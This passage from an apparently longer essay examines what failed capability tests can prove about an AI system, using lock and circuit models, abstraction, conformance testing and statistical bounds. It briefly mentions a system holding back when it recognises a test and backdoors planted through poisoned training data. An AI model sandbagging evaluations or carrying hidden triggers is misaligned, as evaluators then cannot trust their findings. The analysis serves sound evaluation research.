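To prove this, suppose the system does the task even though the model never reaches a marked state. Then some run of the system, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, ends in a state where it does the task. The model covers the starting state and every input, so h(s₀) is a starting state of the model and each input has a counterpart. The model also includes every transition, so h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is a run of the model. The merging doesn't hide the capability, so h(sₙ) is marked. The model therefore reaches a marked state, which contradicts the assumption.

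This argument does not require the model to be determinate or each of its runs to match a run of the system. The model can have extra runs without invalidating the proof, but if any of them reaches a marked state, the proof does not apply.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long prove a much more general version for computer programs in *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994). They show that every path through the program's states corresponds to a path through the model's. So if a claim about all paths, such as "the alarm never sounds before the counter reaches zero", is true of the model, it is also true of the program. A claim that some path exists may not carry over, because merging states can add paths to the model that the program lacks.

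### What fails without each condition

The jammed lock may also have a keyhole that lets the caretaker move the bolt with a metal key. The model "stays closed" is still correct about the keypad, but it doesn't include the metal key as an input, so it can't support the claim that nobody can open the door. An evaluator makes the same mistake by testing a system only with typed prompts and then making a claim about a product that also accepts images. Starting states can cause a similar error. One press can't open the working lock from state A, but it can if the last visitor pressed 4 and 7 and walked away. Likewise, a system that keeps notes from earlier conversations doesn't always start in the state the evaluators tested.

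The sample model of the working lock fails because it omits a transition. The tester pressed each of the ten keys many times and would have noticed an open door. The lock's closed states have 30 transitions, one for each combination of state and key, and the sample model includes 29 of them. The missing transition, from C to "open", is the only one that opens the lock. Testing another thousand sequences wouldn't help unless one of them contained the code.

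Merging states can hide a capability. Suppose a tester watches only a light on the keypad, which is green whether the lock is open or closed. All the working lock's states merge into "green", and every key leads from "green" to "green". This model covers every key and includes every transition, so it is a true homomorphism of the working lock. It proves that the light never turns red. If the tester leaves "green" unmarked, the model seems to certify that the lock can't open, which is false. If they mark "green" because it includes the open state, the model starts in a marked state and can't certify that the lock stays closed.

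Scoring software can hide a success in the same way. If it recognises an exploit only in a particular format, it groups a working exploit in another format with failures. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, rules this out by requiring any two merged states to agree on the properties being checked. A proof of absence only requires marking a merged state whenever at least one of its members does the task, though this produces some false alarms.

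### Over-approximations and sample models

An over-approximation contains at least the system's behaviour, while a sample model contains at most that. They therefore support opposite kinds of claim.

| Model | If it reaches a marked state | If it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The system may or may not be able to do the task | The system cannot do the task |
| Sample model | The system has done the task | The system may or may not be able to do the task |
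| Homomorphism that keeps successes apart from failures | The system can do the task | The system cannot do the task |

The entries assume that all three models cover the inputs in the range and score the outcomes correctly. A record of failed attempts belongs in the second row of the last column, although people often read it as if it belonged in the first row.

Software engineering has a standard distinction between sound and unsound methods. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) calls a method sound if no conclusion drawn from the simplified description is wrong about the program. Debugging is unsound because it leaves out some executions, and bounded model checking is unsound because it examines executions only up to a certain length. A capability evaluation usually has both limitations, since it omits untried prompts and cuts off long runs at a time limit.

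Cousot also explains that, for any non-trivial property of programs, no automatic method can always finish, never wrongly clear a program and never raise a false alarm. A designer has to give up one of these. Testing always finishes, and any capability it finds is real, but it can miss some. Over-approximation can't miss a capability, but it may raise false alarms. If the worry is that a developer will release a dangerous system by mistake, false alarms are better than missed capabilities. But Cousot points out that unsound tools, which can wrongly clear a program, are easy to design, while sound tools that always finish are much harder.

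An exact model, in which a claim is true if and only if it is true of the system, would avoid both faults. Clarke and his co-authors gave conditions for exactness in 1994, but found that it generally allowed very little simplification. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes weak from strong preservation of properties. Under weak preservation, a property that is true in the model is guaranteed to be true of the system, but one that is false in the model may still be true of the system. Weak preservation is enough for an absence claim and allows much more simplification than exactness does.

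### Simulation and abstraction in computer science

Computer scientists arrived at these ideas by trying to prove programs correct. In 1970 Robin Milner, then at Swansea, handwrote a memo about programmers who store data in an unnatural form for efficiency but still think of it in its natural form. *where simulation came from* (2025) recounts one of his examples, a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a text, turning "foo" into "fbarbar" when "bar" replaces each "o". The real program works on arrays of characters, but the programmer has in mind an ideal program, never written, that works on whole strings. Milner made the mapping between the two explicit, so that a proof of the ideal program's correctness would also cover the real one. Automata theorists already had such a mapping, which they called a weak homomorphism, and Milner renamed it simulation.

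His method of proof was to list every pair of related states and check each one separately. For the jammed lock, this takes 30 checks, one for each combination of state and key. These checks cover all 10^20 sequences of twenty key presses and every longer sequence, which no testing programme could do by trying sequences one at a time.

*An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) shows that simulation is a quasi-ordering. This means that every program simulates itself, and that if program A simulates B and B simulates C, then A simulates C. An analyst can therefore simplify a system in stages. If the three conditions hold at every stage, an absence claim about the simplest model is also true of the system.

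In model checking, a model simulates a system if it can match every step the system takes and keep doing so from the states they reach. Bisimulation, which David Park formulated in 1981 by refining Milner's ideas, requires the system to match every step of the model too. Sangiorgi's *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011) traces its discovery to computer science, modal logic and set theory at about the same time. The working lock's over-approximation simulates the lock, but the two are not bisimilar, because if someone starts by pressing 2, the model can go straight to "open" and the lock can't. Bisimulation is the right relation if presence claims need to carry over as well, but for an absence claim the model only has to simulate the system.

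Abstract interpretation, introduced by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in 1977, is a way to build over-approximations. It runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. If x is described as "odd", then x times x is "odd" too, whatever its value. If a description doesn't determine which branch the program takes, the analysis allows for both. Clarke, Grumberg and Long use this technique to derive a model directly from a program's text, without listing the program's states. They verified a circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states this way.

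In a smaller example, they extended the odd-and-even table to verify a multiplier for 16-bit numbers, which has more than four billion possible pairs of inputs. They kept one factor in full but replaced the other factor and the result with their remainders after division by 5. They then checked that the result always had the right remainder, and repeated the check with 7, 9, 11 and 32. Each model loses almost everything about the numbers. But any two different numbers below 110,880 (the product of the five divisors) differ in at least one of the remainders, and a 16-bit result is always below 65,536. Together, the five models therefore prove that the result is exactly right. The checks took just under 30 minutes in total on a workstation of the time, while checking the same claims on the full multiplier was impractical.

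The proof applies only when the multiplier doesn't signal an overflow (a product too large for 16 bits). It rules out wrong answers in those cases, but a useless multiplier that signalled an overflow every time would also have passed. Clarke and his co-authors excluded that possibility with another model, which keeps only the number of binary digits in each quantity. If the two factors have at most 16 digits in total, the product fits, and if they have 18 or more, it overflows. With 17 digits, the model can't determine whether the product fits, so they made no claim about that case.

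### False alarms and refinement

An over-approximation may reach a marked state that the system cannot reach. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into "go" gives a model that can stay at "go" forever, because the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. Checking the model therefore gives a false alarm about the claim that the light always turns red again, which is true of the real light.

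The program can use a false alarm to improve the model. It finds a path in the model that violates the claim and checks whether the real system can follow it. If the system can, the program has found a real fault. If not, the program finds where the path stops being possible, splits the merged state there, and starts again.

Suppose we want to know whether two presses can open the working lock from state A. In the two-state over-approximation, a single press of 2 opens it. This is a false alarm, because the real lock doesn't respond, so we separate C from A and B. Key 2 now leads to "open" only from C, but key 7 can still lead from the merged state of A and B to C. The model therefore opens after 7 and 2, which is another false alarm. After we separate A from B, the shortest route to "open" is 4, 7 and 2, which proves that two presses are not enough.

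By then the model has become the full lock, whereas two states were enough for the claim about the missing 2 key. How much an analyst can simplify depends on the claim as well as the system, so it would be misleading to call a model good or bad without saying what one wants to prove.

Clarke and colleagues also applied the method to an industrial design, a Fujitsu circuit with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code, which was too large for the model checkers they had used before. After three refinements, their program found a subtle error in the design. They prove that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a false alarm is computationally hard (NP-hard), so the program uses a reasonably good one instead.

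An evaluator of a language model could carry out part of this procedure. If some series of prompts leads to an exploit in the simplified model, they can test the series on the language model. But if it doesn't produce the exploit, that result doesn't show them how to split the simplified model's states correctly. The refinement program can compute which transitions the new states need from the circuit's design. An evaluator with only a record of responses would have to guess, and a wrong guess could remove a real danger from the simplified model along with the false alarm.

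### What logic adds about existential claims

Logicians have worked out which claims a homomorphism preserves. A homomorphism in their sense has to preserve only the relations that hold, so the model may contain steps that the system lacks, as an over-approximation does. *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* (2016) defines an existential-positive claim as one built from basic statements with only "and", "or" and "there is", such as "there is a starting state with a step to a state in which the lock is open". The homomorphism preservation theorem covers claims in first-order logic, where "there is" and "every" range over individual states. According to the theorem, such a claim always carries over from a structure to its homomorphic images if and only if it is equivalent to an existential-positive one. *An Improved Homomorphism Preservation Theorem From Lower Bounds in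 Circuit Complexity* (2016) notes that this remains true for finite structures, although two similar theorems fail there.

If a capability claim that is true of the system must also be true of the model, then whenever the model lacks the capability, so does the system. "The system can do the task within n steps" is existential-positive for each n, so if the model can't do the task within n steps, neither can the system, which agrees with the proof above. The theorem doesn't give this guarantee for capabilities of a different form, such as "the system can get stuck". That claim means that some reachable state has no next step, and "no next step" is a negation. An over-approximation may have a way out where the system has none, so a model that never gets stuck doesn't prove that the system never does. Clarke and colleagues note the same limitation for deadlock.

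The claim "the system can break into the network whatever the defender does" causes similar trouble because it implicitly covers every move the defender could make. If the model gives the defender moves that a real defender lacks, the attack may fail in the model even though it would succeed in the real network. An evaluator should therefore write a capability in logical form before relying on a simplified model to rule it out.

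### Small errors over long tasks

The proof has to change when a system's outputs are random. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. If the software samples from the whole vocabulary, any text up to the maximum length is a possible output, including every working exploit that fits. A strict over-approximation would have to allow all of these texts, so it would rule nothing out. We can still ask whether the probability of success is below some threshold, and the simplified model only has to be approximately right to answer that.

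Let ε be the largest error in a single step. More precisely, for every state and every input in the range, the system and the model differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any set of merged next states. Now run the two side by side on the same inputs, starting from corresponding states. We can couple their random choices so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they separate at the next step with probability at most ε. The probability that they still agree after n steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)^n. If the system does the task within n steps, either the model has also reached a marked state or the two have separated. So

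P(system does the task within n steps) ≤ P(model reaches a marked state within n steps) + 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

The added term is at most nε. The same bound holds for a user who chooses each input after seeing the last response, if the model's probability is calculated for the best such strategy.

Suppose the jammed lock is worn, so that each key press has a 0.1% chance of shaking it open. A model in which the lock always stays closed is wrong by at most 0.001 at each press. The bound on the chance that the lock opens is 1% after 10 presses, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. This bound is also the true probability, so nobody could tighten it without knowing more about the lock. Keeping it below 1% for 1,000 presses would require an error of about one in 100,000 at each press. An AI system that writes and runs code may take thousands of steps on a long task, and far more if each token counts as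 a step, so a model that is accurate over one step may give almost no guarantee about the whole task.

For many systems the bound will be pessimistic, because it counts every disagreement between system and model as completing the task. A more serious problem in practice is that ε has to hold in every state, whereas evaluators usually measure an average. If someone presses keys at random on the working lock, each press has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the code, so "stays closed" is on average as accurate for the working lock as for the worn one. With that average as ε, the formula appears to limit the chance of opening the lock in three presses to 0.3%. But someone who knows the code will open it every time, because the model's error is 1 for key 2 in state C.

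### Why the record cannot supply the conditions

The three conditions hold for the jammed lock but not for the working one, yet the tester has the same record for both. A record of failures therefore cannot establish the conditions or entail the absence claim, so the tester needs knowledge from another source.

A developer can list a product's input channels from its design, but the list doesn't show what the system does with everything that arrives through them. Evaluators can read the outputs they have and check that the scoring software hasn't classed a success as a failure. The transitions are the hardest part of the missing knowledge to get. Clarke, Grumberg and Long could include them all because they started from the program's text, which determines every step. Even then, as Cousot points out, people often leave the relation between a system and its model implicit, and a check that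 is sound for the model may be unsound for the system.

A language model's weights and surrounding code determine every transition, or its probability, but a table of prompts and scores doesn't contain that information. The tester of the locks could settle the matter by opening the case and finding the burnt-out motor or, if they knew how many internal states the lock might have, by trying enough sequences.

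## What a finite set of tests can determine

The number of key sequences a tester needs to tell the two locks apart depends on what the tester may assume about them. Edward Moore, an American mathematician, worked out the general case in "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" (1956). His machines have finitely many states and no randomness. As with Ashby's sealed box, an experimenter applies inputs and records outputs. In what Moore calls a multiple experiment, the experimenter has several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state.

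*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes a theorem by Moore that, for any experiment on any machine, some other machine would have produced the same outcome, though a further experiment could tell the two apart. If the longest run in the experiment had N inputs, the other machine only has to count its inputs, copy the original for the first N and then do something else. For example, a lock that stays closed for 10,000 presses and opens at the next one, whatever the key, would match a jammed lock's record in any experiment with runs of up to 10,000 presses.

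Fields concludes that observations can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no others. A table of observed transitions may be the whole table of a small machine or part of the table of a larger one. Scientists can still adopt the simpler machine as a hypothesis, as they routinely do, but the observations can't establish that it is complete.

The lock that counts to 10,000 needs 10,002 states, so anyone testing a machine known to have at most four states can rule that lock out. Moore showed that a long enough experiment can identify a machine if the number of states has a known limit and the machine can get from each state to every other. The experiment can't determine the names of the states or any differences that no experiment could reveal.

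A tester who can return the lock to its starting state doesn't need Moore's proviso. If a lock with at most m states can be opened, the shortest sequence that opens it never passes through the same state twice, because cutting out the loop would give a shorter one. That sequence therefore has at most m − 1 presses, so the tester can determine whether the lock can be opened by trying all 10^(m−1) sequences of m − 1 presses.

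| Most states the lock may have | Sequences to try | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | under 3 hours |
| 5 | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 7 | 1 million | 116 days |
| 11 | 10 billion | about 3,200 years |

The working lock has four states, and its code, 4-7-2, is among the 1,000 sequences in the first row. If the jammed lock stays closed for all 1,000, a tester who knows the limit on its number of states has proved that it never opens. A cleverer choice of sequences would not make the last row practical to test. For every ten-digit code there is an eleven-state lock that opens to that code alone, and each press completes at most one code, so ruling out all of these locks takes at least ten billion presses.

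### Conformance testing

Engineers usually have a specification and want to know whether a machine conforms to it, a problem Moore also posed. Lee and Yannakakis recount in *Conformance Testing* that the Soviet researcher Vasilevskii later proved upper and lower bounds on the required length of such a test but gave no efficient way to construct one. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow (1978), an engineer at Bell Laboratories, supplied a method for machines that the tester can reliably reset.

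Chow's method compares a design that has n states with a correct version that has at most m. The same comparison works when the design is correct and the machine in doubt is a black box. Each test sequence has three parts. The first takes the design to one of its states, often followed by one further transition. The second is a string of up to m − n inputs, and the tests include every such string. The third comes from a "characterization set", a set of input sequences chosen so that any two different states of the design produce different outputs for at least one of them. These outputs show which state the machine has reached. Chow proves that if the two machines produce the same outputs for all the test sequences, they do so for every input sequence.

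The ending is necessary because a machine can give the right output and still move to the wrong state. Testers often just check that every transition has run at least once, which can miss this error. In a process-control design with five states and four inputs, Chow's 48 test sequences revealed a subtle error that running every transition once might have missed.

The middle strings check for extra states, and they are why the method takes so much testing. If no extra states are possible, a machine with n states and p inputs needs a test whose length is at most on the order of pn³, according to Lee and Yannakakis. There are p^(m−n) middle strings of the full length, so each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the work by about p. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, Chow needed about 400 sequences, which revealed eight errors. Allowing for one extra state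 would have taken roughly 7,000 sequences, and allowing for three, more than two million.

In all three of his applications, Chow assumes that the correct version has no more states than the design. He says this limit is a guess based on human judgement. Lee and Yannakakis make the same assumption and explain that without some limit, a test of any length might fail to reach the "bad" part of the machine.

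A language model has a limited number of states because, as Peleska (2008) notes, hardware makes every real system finite. Peleska adds that the number is far too large for this kind of testing to be practical. If a model's next output depends only on the text so far, apart from random numbers, each possible text is a state. The limit therefore rules out almost nothing that an evaluator would want to rule out.

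### The hidden interval

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove a similar result for systems without memory, which respond to each input separately. They represent such a system as a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) that turns n input bits into one output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates.

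Their "counting capability", C(f), is the number of the 2^n possible n-bit inputs for which the circuit f outputs 1. They use an output of 1 to stand for a wrong answer, so C(f) = 0 means the system is always right. If 1 instead stands for doing a dangerous task, C(f) = 0 means the system never does the task, which is an absence claim.

An evaluator who sees only outputs may test up to T inputs, choosing each one based on earlier results and using random numbers if they like. They must then estimate C(f) to within a margin M. Suppose n is large enough, the limit on circuit size is at least a certain fixed multiple of n, and T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2). Then, by the theorem, no evaluator can succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every circuit within the size limit.

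In the proof, each input is a whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, and a coin toss decides which of two kinds of circuit is used. If the coin lands heads, the circuit outputs 0 for every number. If it lands tails, the circuit outputs 1 for 2M + 1 consecutive numbers, starting at a random place, and 0 for all others.

First suppose the evaluator doesn't use random numbers. As long as every output is 0, they test the same inputs whichever way the coin landed. The chance that any of these inputs falls in the hidden interval is at most T(2M + 1)/2^n, which is at most 1/4. So if the coin lands tails, the evaluator sees only zeros with probability at least 3/4. When that happens, they give the same estimate as for heads.

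The true count is 0 if the coin lands heads and 2M + 1 if it lands tails, so no estimate is within M of both. If the evaluator's estimate after seeing only zeros is M or less, they are wrong whenever the coin lands tails and the interval stays hidden, which happens with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the estimate is more than M, they are wrong whenever the coin lands heads, which happens with probability 1/2. Either way, they fail more than a third of the time.

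Random numbers don't help, because an evaluator who uses them is in effect choosing at random among evaluators who don't. Each of those fails at least 3/8 of the time, so the average does too, and there must be at least one circuit on which the evaluator fails that often. (The figure of 1/4 is slightly too low for long intervals, which have fewer possible starting places because they can't run past the last number. The corrected figure is still below 1/3, and the theorem survives.)

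A 40-bit input, the size of five characters of plain text, can take 2^40 values, or about 1.1 trillion. With a single hidden exception, M is 0, the interval contains one number, and the condition becomes T ≤ 2^38. An evaluator could therefore run about 275 billion tests, which would take almost nine years at a thousand a second, and still have only a one in four chance of finding the exception. A million tests would have about a one in a million chance of finding it. Even with a margin of 500,000 errors, about 275,000 tests are too few to distinguish a system with no exceptions from one with a million.

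### Why a small circuit is no easier to test

Limiting a circuit's size restricts its possible behaviours but does little to exclude hidden exceptions, because an exception needs few gates. A circuit can recognise one particular 40-bit number with at most 79 gates, made up of up to 40 NOT gates for the bits that should be 0 and 39 AND gates to combine the results. Recognising an interval takes two comparisons, one with its first number and one with its last, and the number of gates for these grows only in proportion to n. A limit strict enough to exclude such circuits would leave only those that could barely read their whole input.

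The evaluator may run far more tests than there are bits in the circuit's complete description and still miss the exception. The exception's position is only 40 bits of information, so 40 yes-or-no questions would find it if each answer halved the remaining possibilities. But each test that outputs 0 rules out only one of 1.1 trillion positions. Similarly, the lock needs only eleven states for a ten-digit code, but finding the code takes billions of attempts.

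Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including the transformers on which current language models are based, but their proof covers only circuits.

### When forty tests are enough

Wu and colleagues also describe a class of functions for which testing works well, called parity functions. Each one uses a fixed selection of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With 40 input bits there are 2^40 parity functions, exactly as many as there are circuits with a single exception. They aren't simpler to build either, since the obvious construction of one that uses all 40 bits takes 156 gates, about twice as many as the exception.

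Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. To see why, take a bit that only one of the functions depends on, and pair each input with the one that differs from it only in that bit. Flipping the bit changes that function's output but not the other's, so the two functions agree on one input in each pair and disagree on the other. A random test therefore exposes a wrong parity function half the time, and the chance that 20 independent tests all fail to expose it is less than one in a million.

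An evaluator who chooses the tests can do even better by trying the 40 inputs that contain a single 1. Each output shows whether the function uses the bit set to 1. If all 40 outputs are 0, the function uses no bits and outputs 0 for every one of the 1.1 trillion inputs. These 40 tests would then prove absence, which 275 billion tests couldn't do for circuits with a possible exception.

Every output of a parity function depends on the same selection of bits, so each test gives information about untested inputs. If a function can have an exception anywhere, testing one number reveals almost nothing about the rest. The 40 tests are a proof only if the function is a parity function. A circuit that outputs 1 only for one number containing several 1s would pass all 40, so the tests can't distinguish it from a parity function.

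### How software testers state their assumptions

In 1969 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. Similarly, one success shows that a system has a capability, but a list of failures does not by itself show that the system lacks it. Dijkstra's remark is too strong as a universal rule, because failures can show absence when combined with an assumption about the system. The 1,000 sequences, for example, show that a lock never opens if we assume it has at most four states. Software engineers have tried to state such assumptions precisely.

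John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart defined two properties of criteria for choosing a set of tests in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975). A criterion is reliable if the program passes all the test sets that satisfy it or fails all of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those test sets reveals the error. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing a single test set that satisfies it proves the program correct.

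Suppose the tester has the working lock, and its opening counts as an error. The criterion "any 300 three-key sequences except 4-7-2" is reliable, because the lock always stays closed, but it isn't valid. "Any 300 three-key sequences" is valid, because some selections include the code, but it isn't reliable, because 70% of them don't. "All 1,000 three-key sequences" is both valid and reliable, because it always includes the code.

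The definitions imply that every criterion is valid, reliable or both for a given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error but passes every permitted test set, so the verdicts all agree and the criterion is reliable. A fixed evaluation suite is always reliable in this sense because it permits only one test set. This consistency is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't show that the suite can reveal the capability in question. Chow notes that the general problem of finding a strategy that is both valid and reliable has no solution, so he considered only designs with finitely many states.

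Marie-Claude Gaudel's *Testing Can Be Formal, Too* (1995) starts from the exhaustive set of tests and reduces it using explicit hypotheses. Under a uniformity hypothesis, a system that passes one test in a group passes all of them. Under a regularity hypothesis, a system that passes every test up to a certain size also passes the larger ones. The limit on the lock's states justifies a regularity hypothesis, because a lock with at most m states that stays closed for every sequence of m − 1 presses also stays closed for longer ones.

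### Which assumptions suit a language model

For a language model, a useful uniformity hypothesis would be that all wordings of a request for an exploit have the same result. CeSIA reports effects of prompt format that are evidence against this hypothesis. Uniformity is much easier to defend where the surrounding software enforces it. If a program strips out formatting before the text reaches the model, two prompts that differ only in formatting become the same input. If the product cuts off every prompt after 2,000 tokens, text after that point cannot affect the output. A developer can prove such facts from the code, but an enormous number of prompts that differ in wording would remain.

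Regularity in length is hard to defend, because a longer prompt can contain a manual, a worked example or a partial solution, any of which might turn failure into success. Regularity in difficulty is more plausible, and it suits Burden's maze solver. It is reasonable to expect that a model that can't exploit the simplest buffer overflows can't exploit complicated ones either, unless a complicated one is famous and its exploit appears in many of the training texts, while the simple ones are new. "Simple" therefore has to mean simple for the model being tested, which the evaluator can't determine from the task alone.

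Two assumptions from conformance testing are easier to meet. Evaluators can reset a language model reliably by starting a fresh copy. Lee and Yannakakis also assume that the machine doesn't change during the experiment, which a developer can check by comparing the weight files. An outside evaluator who reaches the model over the internet has only its outputs, and matching outputs don't show that the company served the same model on both days of a two-day test. Similarly, in an example from Fields, a Geiger counter typically records 3 counts per second both one metre from a certain cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source with four times the activity, so the reading doesn't show which source is there.

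### What Rice's theorem adds

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Cousot describes the resulting trade-off between missed errors, false alarms and methods that never finish. The theorem does not by itself settle whether an evaluator can certify a particular system, because it rules out only a method that works for every program.

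The theorem depends on programs that can use unlimited memory. A model with fixed weights and maximum prompt and output lengths is finite, so an algorithm could in principle run it on every prompt with every sequence of random choices. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the program that can print only digits. It matters mainly when an evaluator wants a general-purpose checker for a scaffold that can write and run arbitrary code, and models the scaffold's memory as unlimited.

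For finite systems, the obstacle is computing time. Even with a complete diagram of a circuit, deciding whether any input makes it output 1 is an NP-complete problem, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Particular circuits can be much easier. For example, anyone who saw the diagram of the 79-gate exception could read the hidden number from the positions of the NOT gates. The evaluator in Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't see the diagram and has too few tests, which unlimited computing power wouldn't make up for.

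### Would training produce such a system?

A critic could reply that a circuit with one exception in a trillion is an artificial mathematical case. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it does well on a vast number of examples. What the model learns from some examples usually carries over to similar ones, and nothing in this process favours an arbitrary exception.

The critic is right that the theorem rules out only an evaluator who succeeds on every circuit. The 3/8 in the proof comes from assigning half the total probability to circuits with hidden intervals. If such circuits have a probability of only 1%, an evaluator who always answers "no exceptions" is wrong at most 1% of the time.

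But this evaluator would be almost as confident without running any tests. If they run a billion random tests on 40-bit inputs and see only zeros, the probability of a single hidden exception falls from 1% to about 0.999%. Nearly all of their confidence comes from the assumption about training, so that assumption needs its own evidence.

However, language models can recite long passages from their training text when a prompt supplies the opening words, even if few other prompts bring those passages out, and such a passage could contain a working exploit. Even if ordinary training rarely produces such exceptions, someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a response that only a particular phrase triggers. Wu and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on the limits of detecting backdoors.

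The most important exceptions may span many similar inputs and arise without anyone intending them. GPT-4 Turbo's success with the Naptime scaffold, for example, came from a whole group of sensible inputs, not a secret phrase. The critic relies on skills carrying over between similar inputs, but this helps evaluators only if their tests include something similar enough to the inputs that work.

An argument about training could still allow a finite set of tests to certify that a language model lacks a capability, as the parity assumption does for a circuit. It would have to show that any trained model that can do the task at all within the stated range does it on at least a certain share of the inputs from which evaluators draw their tests. If that share were 1%, 500 independent random tests would miss the capability less than once in a hundred. Nobody has proved anything of this kind for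 a large language model, and Wu and colleagues leave open which properties of a class of models would make such certification possible.

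## What a run of failures shows about the rate of success

A run of failures can put an upper limit on a system's success rate, but it can't show that the system never does the task unless there is also a proof that training rules out rare exceptions. The upper limit requires an assumption only about how the evaluator chose the trials, not about how the system works.

Suppose an evaluator draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution. Let p be the probability that the system succeeds on one draw, counting both the choice of input and any randomness in the system. The chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

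(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is close to 3/n. This approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so using it is cautious. After 300 failures, the exact bound is 0.994% and the approximation is 1%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator needs 2,995,731 trials without a success, which would take almost six years at one minute per trial on one machine.

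The 95% confidence level describes the method. If the true rate is 1% or more, fewer than one evaluation in twenty will produce 300 failures in a row. The probability that the rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

Evaluators can easily overstate n. Suppose they run 30 prompts ten times each, and whether the system succeeds depends only on the prompt. The ten repetitions of a prompt then give the same result, so there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. The formula also assumes that the system behaves the same in tests as in use, which is false if it holds back when it recognises a test.

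### A low rate over many attempts

A system with a success rate of 0.5% fails 300 trials in a row about 22% of the time. An evaluator who saw such a run would correctly report that the rate is below 1%. But someone who makes 1,000 attempts with the same system has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough if they can recognise a working exploit.

The table shows how many failures it takes to draw a useful conclusion about 1,000 attempts. The last column assumes the true success rate equals the bound.

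| Failures without a success | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator needs about 298 failures for every attempt the attacker will make. If the evaluator runs only as many tests as the attacker will make attempts, and all of them fail, the results would still be consistent, at the same confidence level, with a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds at least once.

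That is the worst case the data allow, and the expected case is milder. If the evaluator initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n failures in a row, the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts is about one half. Those odds are still a poor basis for releasing a system that could help someone cause a disaster.

### Making absence the claim that needs evidence

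Most statistical tests assume there is no effect unless the data show otherwise. For a dangerous capability, this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since an evaluator who runs very few trials will almost never refute the assumption. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, reverse the burden. Their test assumes that the system succeeds at a rate of at least p₀, a safety threshold, and concludes that the rate is lower only if there are few enough successes in n trials.

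With a threshold of 1% and a 5% limit on wrong clearance, the shortest test has 299 trials and allows no successes. Even a safe system with a success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would fail this test about 26% of the time, because a single chance success is enough to fail it. Allowing one success requires 473 trials but lets this system pass 92% of the time. The longer test has more statistical power, meaning it is more likely to clear a system whose rate is in fact below the threshold.

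Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a procedure based on the sequential probability ratio test. After every trial, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far are under two success rates. With rates of 0.1% and 1%, each failure is about 1.009 times as probable under the lower rate, while each success is ten times as probable under the higher one. The evaluator multiplies these ratios together and stops when the results are 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other, which limits both kinds of error to about 5%. If the true rate is 0.1%, this takes a little over 400 trials on average, compared with 628 for a fixed-length test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

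Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Suppose a system has 20 dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold rate, and an evaluator tests them independently with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one. The chance of wrongly clearing at least one is then 64%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply, divides the permitted error among the tests, so each gets 0.25% instead of 5%. This roughly doubles the number of failures needed for each capability, from 299 to 597, because that number grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

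The other correction, due to Simes, sorts the results from strongest to weakest and applies a looser limit to each successive one. On its own, it tests the assumption that the system has all 20 capabilities, so rejecting that assumption shows only that at least one is absent. No correction is necessary if an evaluator makes a single claim that all 20 are absent, provided that every separate test passes. If that claim is false, at least one capability is present, and that capability's own test would pass at most 5% of the time.

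Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. As an illustration, 50 failures in 50 trials give an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate, which is too high to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. A system with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail all 50 trials 61% of the time.

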